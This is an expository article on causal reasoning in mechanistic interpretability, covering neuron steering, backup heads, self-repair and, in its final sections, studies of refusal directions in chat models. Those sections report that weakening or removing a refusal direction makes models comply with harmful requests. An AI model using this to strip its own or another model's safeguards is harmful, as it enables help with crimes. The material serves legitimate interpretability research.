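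To find a set, they run the model on variations of the prompt and record each neuron's highest activation and average attribution score. They will hold each neuron at 6.5 times its highest activation. Starting with the highest-scoring neuron, they add neurons one at a time and keep those that raise the precision. Once precision reaches 0.9, they try removing each neuron and discard any the set doesn't need. In a set of two or more, each remaining neuron is much like Mackie's short circuit, in that it isn't enough alone but is a non-redundant part of a sufficient set that may itself be unnecessary.

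Yu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Sets averaging 1.53 neurons kept the output the same 91.92 per cent of the time on sentences from film reviews, and sets averaging 2.82 neurons did so 92.60 per cent of the time on factual sentences. Holding the neurons with the highest attribution scores worked much less well, even with tuned multipliers. Precision on the film reviews was about 46 per cent for the top three neurons and 31 per cent for the top ten. Yu and colleagues conclude that high attribution doesn't guarantee that a neuron is necessary or sufficient.

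The units they call neurons come from Circuit Tracer, a tool that replaces parts of a model with more interpretable approximations. These units are therefore closer to learned features than to the neurons that Arora and colleagues steered.

The multiplier of 6.5 also limits what the result shows. A unit held at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation is far outside its range on those prompts. At that strength, it might make the model produce one particular word whatever the prompt was. It would then have perfect precision, but this wouldn't explain why the model chose that word originally. Yu and colleagues warn that too large a multiplier can exaggerate the importance of a single neuron. They chose 6.5 after trying different values, to balance small sets with high precision.

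The same limit applies to Yu and colleagues' most striking demonstration. They used a few Chinese prompts to find units that keep the output in Chinese, then held those units fixed while the model completed English sentences. The model answered in Chinese 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent with prompting and 14.8 per cent when they held Circuit Tracer's top five units fixed. They say that their method "accurately isolates the specific mechanism for language selection", but they showed only that the units are usually sufficient for Chinese output at that strength. If the units are the mechanism the model normally uses, removing them should stop it from completing Chinese prompts in Chinese.

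### How hard to push

Experimenters need a principled way to choose the strength of an intervention, and *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) proposes one. As an experimenter pushes a neuron harder, the behaviour may flip, and eventually the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. Pushing the neuron controls the behaviour only if the flip comes before the collapse. Liu calls the range of strengths between the flip and the collapse the control window.

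Whenever a neuron is active, it adds some multiple of a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream $r$. An experimenter who pushes it with strength $t$ changes the stream to $r + tv$. Later layers rescale the stream before using it, so what matters to them is its direction and not its length. In most cases $v$ starts out almost at right angles to $r$, and a harder push turns the stream further towards $v$. Liu defines the neuron's budget as

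$$B = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is the strength at which the push is as long as the original stream. With $g = t/B$, the cosine of the angle between the new stream and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

This is 0 with no push and about 0.71 at a push of one budget, and it approaches 1 as the push becomes much larger than everything else.

One of Liu's examples is a neuron in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. The switch comes at a cosine of about 0.32 (a push of roughly 0.34 budgets) and the collapse at about 0.84 (roughly 1.55 budgets). Another neuron, in Llama 3.1 8B, makes the model multiply when it should add, so it would answer "3 + 4 =" with 12. Its switch comes at a cosine between 0.3 and 0.4, and its collapse is also near 0.84.

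Because of these windows, testing a neuron at only one fixed strength can be misleading. Suppose two neurons both have a window from 0.34 to 1.55 budgets, but the first has a budget of 10 and the second a budget of 100. The first controls the behaviour at strengths between 3.4 and 15.5, and the second at strengths between 34 and 155. At a strength of 20, pushing the first destroys the text and pushing the second does nothing. An experimenter who tried only that strength would wrongly report that neither neuron controls the behaviour.

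Liu admits that the condition for control is close to a definition. The theory makes a real prediction only if it gives the locations of the flip and the collapse in advance. It predicts the collapse better than the flip. For random neurons in five Qwen and Llama models, the average collapse came at 1.37 to 1.65 budgets, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B it came at only 0.31, which Liu attributes to a residual stream whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. Liu has no formula for the flip, and has to measure it or estimate it from similar behaviours. Liu also predicted in advance whether each of 15 other neurons had a window. Eleven predictions were right, one more than if Liu had guessed "yes" every time.

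Liu also explains why gradient scores can miss neurons that control a behaviour. A gradient describes the effect of a very small push. If a push of strength $t$ changes the score for a behaviour by roughly

$$\alpha t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2$$

then the gradient at the start is $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the neuron looks irrelevant, even though a larger push may have a large effect. Pressing a light switch very gently is a similarly poor test of whether it controls the light. In a pool of 61 neurons, the gradient ranked the arithmetic neuron last, and the language neuron fell in the bottom few per cent by the same kind of score. Neurons with long vectors tend to get high gradient scores, but they also have small budgets, so pushing them soon makes the text collapse.

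This doesn't discredit every gradient-based score. Liu tested a simple gradient for the next token and makes no claim about more elaborate methods. Arora and colleagues used a more elaborate method to find the "say a capital" neuron, which did control the answer. The formula doesn't provide a better way to search, either. When Liu ranked 200 neurons by $\beta$, the ranking put forward neurons that had no effect on their own.

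Measuring only the next token can also hide a neuron's effect. Changing the arithmetic neuron never produced a multiplication answer within the first six tokens at any of 13 strengths, and the answer first appeared at the eighth token. But changing the language neuron could switch the output from the first token.

These effects depend on which neuron is pushed. For each of the two neurons, Liu pushed ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for budget, and none produced the switch. The model went on adding correctly or writing fluent English. The language neuron made the model write Chinese even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. Pushing either of the two neurons at the right strength is therefore sufficient for its switch on the prompts that Liu tried. To show that either neuron is necessary, Liu would have to remove it on prompts where the model already writes Chinese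 or multiplies without a push.

Liu argues that such neurons select a behaviour rather than compute it. The argument is based on a handful of neurons, but it is plausible for these two. Inside the window, the model still gives correct products. A push along one fixed vector can't compute a different product for each pair of numbers, so other parts of the model must do the multiplication.

When Liu stopped pushing the arithmetic neuron, the model mostly went back to adding, but it mostly kept writing in Chinese after a push on the language neuron ended. Liu then gave the model a Chinese opening without any push, and it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after an ordinary opening. The push explains why the model switched to Chinese, but the Chinese text already in its context better explains why it continued.

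## What if other components can take over?

As with the two gene complexes, removing a component may leave the behaviour unchanged, even though that component produced it on the normal run, because another component can take over.

### Two heads, one answer

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each supply the right answer to a prompt. Let $A = 1$ when head A is in place and $A = 0$ when a researcher has removed it, and likewise for B. If $Y = 1$ means that the model gives the answer, then

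$$Y = A \lor B$$

Both heads are active on this prompt. Removing either one alone changes nothing, and removing both stops the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Now suppose instead that B stays silent while A is in place, and supplies the answer only if A is missing. To describe this we need another variable, $B_{\text{out}}$, for what B contributes:

$$B_{\text{out}} = B \land \lnot A, \qquad Y = A \lor B_{\text{out}}$$

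The removals have the same results as before, but on a normal run A supplies the answer and B contributes nothing. This is preemption, as when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's shatters it just before Billy's would have.

Lawyers often use a "but for" test, which counts A as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without A. Neither head passes this test under overdetermination or preemption. The test therefore implies that neither head caused the answer, even though under preemption one head produced it alone.

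### Freezing the backup

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, that handles such cases better. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes their definitions as by far the most influential, although dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version. A factor, or a combination of factors, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

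1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some set of other variables (possibly empty), if we hold those variables at the values they actually had and change the factor, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. The factor contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

Under preemption, B's output was zero in the original run. If we hold it at zero and remove A, the answer disappears, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because if we remove B, A still supplies the answer, whatever else we hold fixed.

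Under overdetermination, heads A and B are both on, and either is enough to produce the answer. If we remove one and hold the other on, the answer stays the same, so neither head is a cause by itself. The pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each head part of a cause. Earlier versions of the definition count each head as a cause because they allow us to suppose that the other head was off, even though it was on.

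Researchers can carry out the second condition's test on a language model by ablating A while patching in B's output from the normal run, so that B cannot react. But they have to know about B first and treat its output as a separate variable. If the only variables are $A$, $B$ and $Y$, both cases reduce to $Y = A \lor B$, and the definition gives the same verdict for both. Halpern accepts that verdicts depend on the choice of variables. He also knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

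### Dividing the credit

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote in favour already matters and has a degree of 1.

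When both heads are active, the answer depends on A only after we remove B, and vice versa, so each head has a degree of 1/2. When B is inactive unless A is removed, B has a degree of 0. A has a degree of 1, because B's output is already zero and we only have to hold it there while we remove A. This requires imagining that B fails to respond when it should. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to remove B instead, and A's degree falls to 1/2.

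Chockler and Halpern link responsibility to fault tolerance: a system can survive failures if no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. Naming a single component as the cause of a behaviour is therefore less justified when the behaviour is better protected against failures.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide credit differently. We add the components one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one adds when its turn comes. With two heads there are only two orders. If $v$ is 1 when the heads in place produce the answer and 0 otherwise, A's share under overdetermination is

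$$\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big]=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

B's share is also 1/2. The table adds a case in which the model needs both heads to answer.

| Test | Both active, either enough | B silent unless A is removed | Both needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "But for" | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's definition | The pair is a cause | A is a cause, B is not | Each is a cause |
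| Degree of responsibility | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1 (or 1/2), B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
| Shapley value | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases. They are a fair summary of how much the model relies on each head across all possible removals, but they assign an idle backup head as much credit as the head that produced the answer.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values. An imaginary bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. SHAP tends to split responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at the score. The actual-cause definition correctly identifies her gender as the cause,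 because if we hold fixed that Alice never failed a credit check and change only her gender, she gets the loan. However, an exact search for actual causes is practical only in very small models, because the number of sets of variables to hold fixed grows exponentially.

### What single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers who ablate components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose a unit's activation is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where the input $x$ is −3 plus 6 from each of two earlier neurons. The activation is about 1.00 with both neurons, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Removing either neuron alone lowers it by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. Researchers who keep only components with an individual effect above 0.1 would discard both neurons.

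It is less clear how often this happens. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do similar work usually each add something measurable, so they can be found. Researchers had, however, already documented examples of preemption. Mueller says a single ablation would reveal the component that normally acts and miss only its backup. That is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but if it makes up for all of it, the ablation reveals neither component.

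Accepting a few omissions might keep the search manageable, but Mueller objects that the omissions could be biased, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. One remedy is to inject activity as well as remove it. If researchers switch on head A in a prompt where neither A nor B is active, and the answer appears, they have found A without knowing anything about B.

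Mueller also warns against assuming that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. In a network, an early neuron may activate a later one that makes an answer more likely, and also trigger something else that makes the answer less likely by the same amount. Removing the early neuron then leaves the answer unchanged, even though both links in the chain are real.

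Patching can therefore show that the early neuron affects the later one, and that the later one affects the output, without showing that the early neuron causes the behaviour. Inferring this from the two results would be safe if every route from the early neuron to the output went through the later one, and if the early neuron could put the later one into any of its states. Mueller thinks single neurons will rarely meet these conditions.

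Ignoring every component with no measurable effect on the output is also a mistake. Pythia 70M, a very small model, continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with 4. Earlier researchers had traced this partly to a feature for "the next item", but their circuit didn't show where that feature got its information, because they had measured effects only on the output. Mueller searched for components that affect the feature itself and found that features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

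### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this task, called indirect object identification, to a circuit of attention heads. Three of them, called name movers, help to write the right name to the output.

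Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show that the model's answer changes little without these three heads. They measure the margin between the model's scores for the two names before it converts scores into probabilities. Ablating all three name movers lowers the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, which means "Mary" goes from about 13 times as likely as "John" to about 10 times. After this ablation, the combined direct contribution of eight other heads, the backup name movers, rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

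In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that layers of Chinchilla 7B also compensate for one another, and called this the Hydra effect. Researchers now use the term self-repair for compensation of either kind. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the most systematic earlier study, by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda. Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the way models rescale the residual stream and partly to neurons that normally erase some of an earlier head's contribution. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

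### Finding a backup by removing something else first

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers. They then rank the heads by

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{name movers removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when they ablate head $u$. A silent backup has no effect in the intact model and a large effect afterwards. An irrelevant head has no effect either time.

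They also prove that no amount of single-component data from the intact model can always replace this comparison. Let $q$ be 1 when the main component is in place and 0 when it is removed, and let $a$ be the activation of a backup. Suppose that the model's output scores are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the contribution that produces the answer. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the term with $a$ vanishes. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero. An irrelevant unit with the same activation would have exactly the same record, so any score based on these records must rank the two equally. Once $q = 0$, the output becomes $z_{\text{base}} + aw$, and ablating the backup removes the answer while ablating the irrelevant unit still does nothing.

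The proof covers activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model, so it doesn't rule out finding a backup by studying the model's weights. It also assumes that the backup contributes nothing while the model is intact, but the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 at that point.

The comparison works well on this circuit. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one of the other candidate heads at random, ranking by growth puts the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gives 76 per cent, so subtracting its effect in the intact model improves the ranking.

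Gong and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of similar size would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. Removing these sets instead gave only about 40 per cent.

Their freezing experiment is close to the one that Halpern's definition requires. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the normal run, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers the margin by about 0.85 when the backups are frozen, compared with 0.28 when they can respond.

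The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests on four mechanisms, heads with more growth tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The team also tested eight other models on repeated text. They added the heads they found to an incomplete circuit of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. This worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but it worked better than adding the next induction heads in only five.

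Removing head A can increase head B's effect even if B was already active. Under overdetermination, where either head alone is enough to produce the behaviour, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 1. To distinguish this from a case where B becomes active only after A is removed, researchers need to check whether B's own output changes.

### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair often happens without other components taking over. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the core's activation along a scale instead of simply deleting it.

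Each statement has a partner that differs only in whether it is true. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. For a dose $\lambda$, the researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint between the two. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 4 for both statements gives a dose of 0 and removes the difference between their activations. Setting it to zero on the true statement, in an attempt to delete the signal, would reverse it instead, because the dose would be −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces.

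For components further along, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution to the correct verdict follows a nearly straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B and true statements, "own" is −0.33 and $\gamma$ is −0.73. At the normal dose the neuron contributes −1.06, which works against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.33, and at −1 it contributes +0.40. Its opposition scales with the core's signal throughout, so it weakens when the signal does. Someone who measured the neuron only before and after an ablation might mistakenly think that it had switched on to help. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight.

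The researchers tested 81 components downstream of the core. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The proportion may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Lines they fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. A simple curve did better, so the response is smooth but not exactly linear.

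They then tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, varying two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they tested fit the pattern, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the known backups. The head with the steepest slope, seven times the next largest, suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, and it does so less when the name movers' signal weakens. The result is somewhat fragile, because two of the seven heads no longer qualify if the fit leaves out the normal dose.

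The two 2026 studies are easier to reconcile than their wording suggests. A negative slope means that a head helps more as the name movers weaken, and a head can do that even if it was already helping slightly. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew gradually as more of the name movers were removed, so the backups don't seem to switch on all at once.

The difference between a backup and a counterweight still matters for what an ablation measures. Suppose A adds 4 to an answer's score and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever A adds, leaving 2. Removing A lowers the score by 2, because the subtraction stops too. If we first freeze the counterweight's output at −2, removing A lowers the score by 4. A's total effect is 2 and its direct effect is 4. Both measurements are correct, and they differ even though no other component has taken over A's job.

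### Searching for a second circuit

Some behaviours may have no backup components. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a living noun such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a non-living one such as "storm". In four models, they looked for the smallest set of connections between components that restored at least 85 per cent of the preference for the appropriate noun. The sets they found contained between 1.7 and 13 per cent of the connections.

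Replacing the activations of only the 20 highest-ranked connections with those from the partner sentence left between 0.014 and 0.056 of the preference. Doing the same to other sets of 20, drawn from the next 180 connections, never left less than 0.58. In a second test, the whole circuit was removed and the rest of the model was searched for another. The best one found had a faithfulness of 0.0004 in GPT-2 small, and the best in Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B scored even lower.

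This is good evidence against a compact second circuit of the kind Punzo and colleagues' method can find. They acknowledge that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or appear only with different data or a different objective.

The choice of what to remove may also have made a backup harder to find. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP, and much of the information about the verb seems to pass through it. Replacing its activation with the one from the partner sentence is a little like changing the verb. A later backup component that relied on the same connection would fail along with the main circuit. Removing only the later parts of the circuit would test for this.

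The result is also limited to sentences like the ones the researchers used. When they changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the full models were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time, but the original circuits were right only 5 to 52 per cent of the time. Other parts of the models must therefore help make the same distinction in those cases.

### What a search can rule out

If a behaviour stops when researchers remove one component and leave the rest free to respond, they don't need to search for a backup, because no other component took over on those prompts. If the behaviour continues, the component may be irrelevant or redundant, and they have to remove other components as well to find out which.

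Researchers can't test every combination of components. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about nine quadrillion sets of 11, the total number of name movers and backups. So when a model keeps a behaviour after an ablation, any claim that nothing else can produce it depends on a limited search. Others can check the claim only if the researchers state which components they removed, in what combinations, by what method and on which prompts.

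If a backup takes over when a component is removed, the component is not necessary for the behaviour on those prompts and is not the only mechanism. It may still have caused the behaviour on the normal run. Researchers can test this by freezing the backup and removing the component again.

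## Is refusal caused by a single direction?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls this behaviour. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Weakening the direction made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests too.

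Few claims about a single component have evidence this good. It covers both necessity and sufficiency and comes from 13 models, whereas the evidence for the "say a capital" neuron comes from one model and one kind of question. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on two small models and again found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests.

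Arditi and colleagues' phrase "mediated by a single direction" could mean that a direction exists that controls refusal, or that only one such direction exists. Their tests support the first reading. They found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may not control refusals that have other causes, such as a model being unable to listen to a recording or a question being too vague to answer.

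### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show which claims different kinds of evidence can support. They rely on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

On the first rung, a researcher asks whether certain activations go together with refusal. Let $y = 1$ if the model refuses, and let $h$ be its activations at some layer. The two are associated if

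$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

which means that knowing the activations helps to predict whether the model will refuse. This licenses the claim that a researcher can read refusal off this layer. It doesn't license the claim that the layer produces the refusal, because something in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal.

On the second rung, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares

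$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y)$$

Arditi and colleagues' experiments support the claim that changing this direction changes how often these models refuse requests like those in the tests. According to Joshi and colleagues, such experiments don't justify calling the direction "the" refusal mechanism, or assuming that the effect will carry over to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

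The third rung concerns what would have happened in a particular case. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a model complied with a harmful request, and the question is what change to its activations would have made it refuse. An answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a model of how the parts of the network interact.

An average effect isn't enough to answer the third-rung question. Suppose a model normally refuses 10 out of 100 harmless requests, and refuses 70 of them when a researcher strengthens a direction. Between 60 and 70 requests switched from an answer to a refusal. The number is 60 if the model still refuses the original ten, and 70 if it now answers all of them.

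Rerunning each prompt with and without the change gives some evidence of whether the change affected the response to that prompt. But chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Joshi and colleagues consider third-rung (counterfactual) guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

A simple example shows why even a perfect second-rung result can't establish "the" mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever

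$$A + B > 5$$

where $A$ and $B$ measure how strongly its activations point along two different directions. On harmful requests both are 3, and on harmless requests both are 0. If a researcher removes either direction on a harmful request, the total falls to 3 and the model stops refusing. If the researcher raises either one to 6 on a harmless request, the model refuses. Someone who had found only $A$ would have excellent evidence that it was both necessary and sufficient, but exactly the same evidence would be available for $B$.

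A direction that controls refusal also may not be the variable that normally determines whether the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues point out that a steering direction may mix several concepts, or may work by a shortcut that the model doesn't otherwise use. They would be more confident in a direction that worked on many kinds of prompt, didn't change other behaviour, and combined predictably with the model's other computations.

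### More than one direction works

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went looking for other directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. In every model they tested, they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ with weights that are never negative:

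$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With two basic directions at right angles, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions, although control over refusal became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

If one direction controls refusal, a slightly tilted version of it probably will too, so a cone's infinitely many directions don't imply many mechanisms. Testing whether any of the directions act independently of one another is more informative.

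Two directions can be perpendicular without being independent. Removing one leaves the other unaffected at that point in the network, just as walking due east doesn't change your latitude. But later layers apply nonlinear functions to the whole vector, so the removal can still affect the other direction there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

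Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations at every layer as closely aligned with the other as before. They found several directions that were very nearly independent of the original direction and of one another. Each still affected refusal, though directions found later tended to have weaker effects. In one model, the effects of several such directions added up, which they take as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal.

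Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that several directions can control it. Two directions could be representationally independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the other, and still feed into a single later component that produces the refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same example responses, which may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

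Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler method. They calculated refusal directions in three standard ways and got different directions. All three reliably controlled refusal in one of their models, and two did in the other. Adding more directions did little to improve control. So one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but several different ones work.

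### Eleven kinds of refusal

All these experiments mainly concern harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six kinds involve safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve things the model can't do, such as handling an unsupported type of file or answering as if it had a body. Two more involve requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. In the last kind, the model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

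Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each kind and compared the directions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(r,s) = \frac{r \cdot s}{\lVert r \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0. In Gemma, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, so they are clearly related but not the same.

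Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between the directions. When Joad and colleagues recalculated a direction from other requests of the same kind, its similarity to the original was about 0.96 to 0.99. Similarity between different directions varied widely from pair to pair. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for wrongly refused harmless ones had a similarity of −0.06. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are unclear or that the model can't carry out.

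Despite these differences, strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of the requests it should refuse, but also more of the harmless ones. When strengthened enough, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse about nine in ten requests or more, whether harmful or harmless. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

Joad and colleagues' comparison is partly an artefact of how strongly they steered the models. Once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between the directions disappear. At a more moderate strength, Gemma refused between 47 per cent of harmless requests, with the direction for incomplete requests, and 100 per cent, with some of the safety directions. The direction for incomplete requests was also clearly weaker than the others in Llama and Qwen. Joad and colleagues note that the non-safety directions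 take effect more gradually, but argue that all the directions follow the same trade-off, in which more correct refusals come with more mistaken ones.

Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Joad and colleagues removed one derived from safety refusals and tested the models on requests unrelated to safety. Gemma had originally refused every request in this test, and it still refused about 30% to 50% of them, depending on the kind of request. The safety direction therefore contributes to many non-safety refusals, but a good share of non-safety refusals still occur without it. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal rates ranged more widely, from 11% to 49%. These rates are harder to interpret because the requests were ones that Gemma had refused, and the other two models may not have refused all of them before the direction was removed.

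The single-direction view has more support when the direction is calculated from a mixture of requests. Joad and colleagues calculated one direction from requests of all 11 kinds. Removing it suppressed refusals broadly across kinds in all three models, whereas removing a direction calculated from only one kind usually had little effect on the others. The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share much of what produces them. But how broadly removing a mixed direction suppressed refusals varied with the model and the sample of requests. In Gemma, most refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities remained.

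Simple geometry shows how one common part could coexist with 11 different directions. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part $c$ and a specialised part $t$ of its own, with all the parts at right angles and equally long. The similarity between any two directions is then

$$\frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2} = \frac12$$

which is in the middle of the typical range. Strengthening any of the directions also strengthens $c$. Averaging all 11 preserves $c$ in full, while the specialised parts together shrink to about 30 per cent of its length. The real directions are less tidy, since unrelated specialised parts could not produce both 0.92 and −0.06.

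Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on correctly refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. At each of three layers in Gemma, they compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each kind. Almost 900 features appeared in the lists for all 11 kinds. Other features were specialised for particular requests, such as transcribing audio or predicting exact future events.

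This probably overstates the size of the common core. Joad and colleagues steered with only ten features at a time, and a list a hundred times longer may include many features that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. Some of the shared features are also hard to label. When the team generated labels automatically, they got "requests with missing content" for one feature using examples from all the datasets, and "requests about malware" for the same feature using examples about crime.

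Wang and colleagues also studied refusals caused by instructions in the prompt. In one example, a model instructed to refuse everything declines to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions at once could not reliably control this behaviour. Removing them had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it also made many responses incoherent. Removing the safety direction had little effect on these refusals either.

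Wang and colleagues infer that refusal in general has a much more complex structure than refusal of harmful requests. That may be right, but they calculated the safety directions from requests, before the model had written anything, and the general ones from completed responses. A direction that distinguishes a finished refusal from a finished answer may reflect what the model has already written and have little influence on whether it refuses.

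### Whether, how and why a model refuses

Strengthening any of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions makes a model more likely to refuse a request. The directions are therefore close to interchangeable as explanations of why it refuses rather than answers, but much less so as explanations of why it refuses in one way rather than another. A steered model asked how to steal money from an old lady might reply that it is only a text-based AI, that it doesn't understand the question, or that stealing is wrong, depending on which direction is strengthened.

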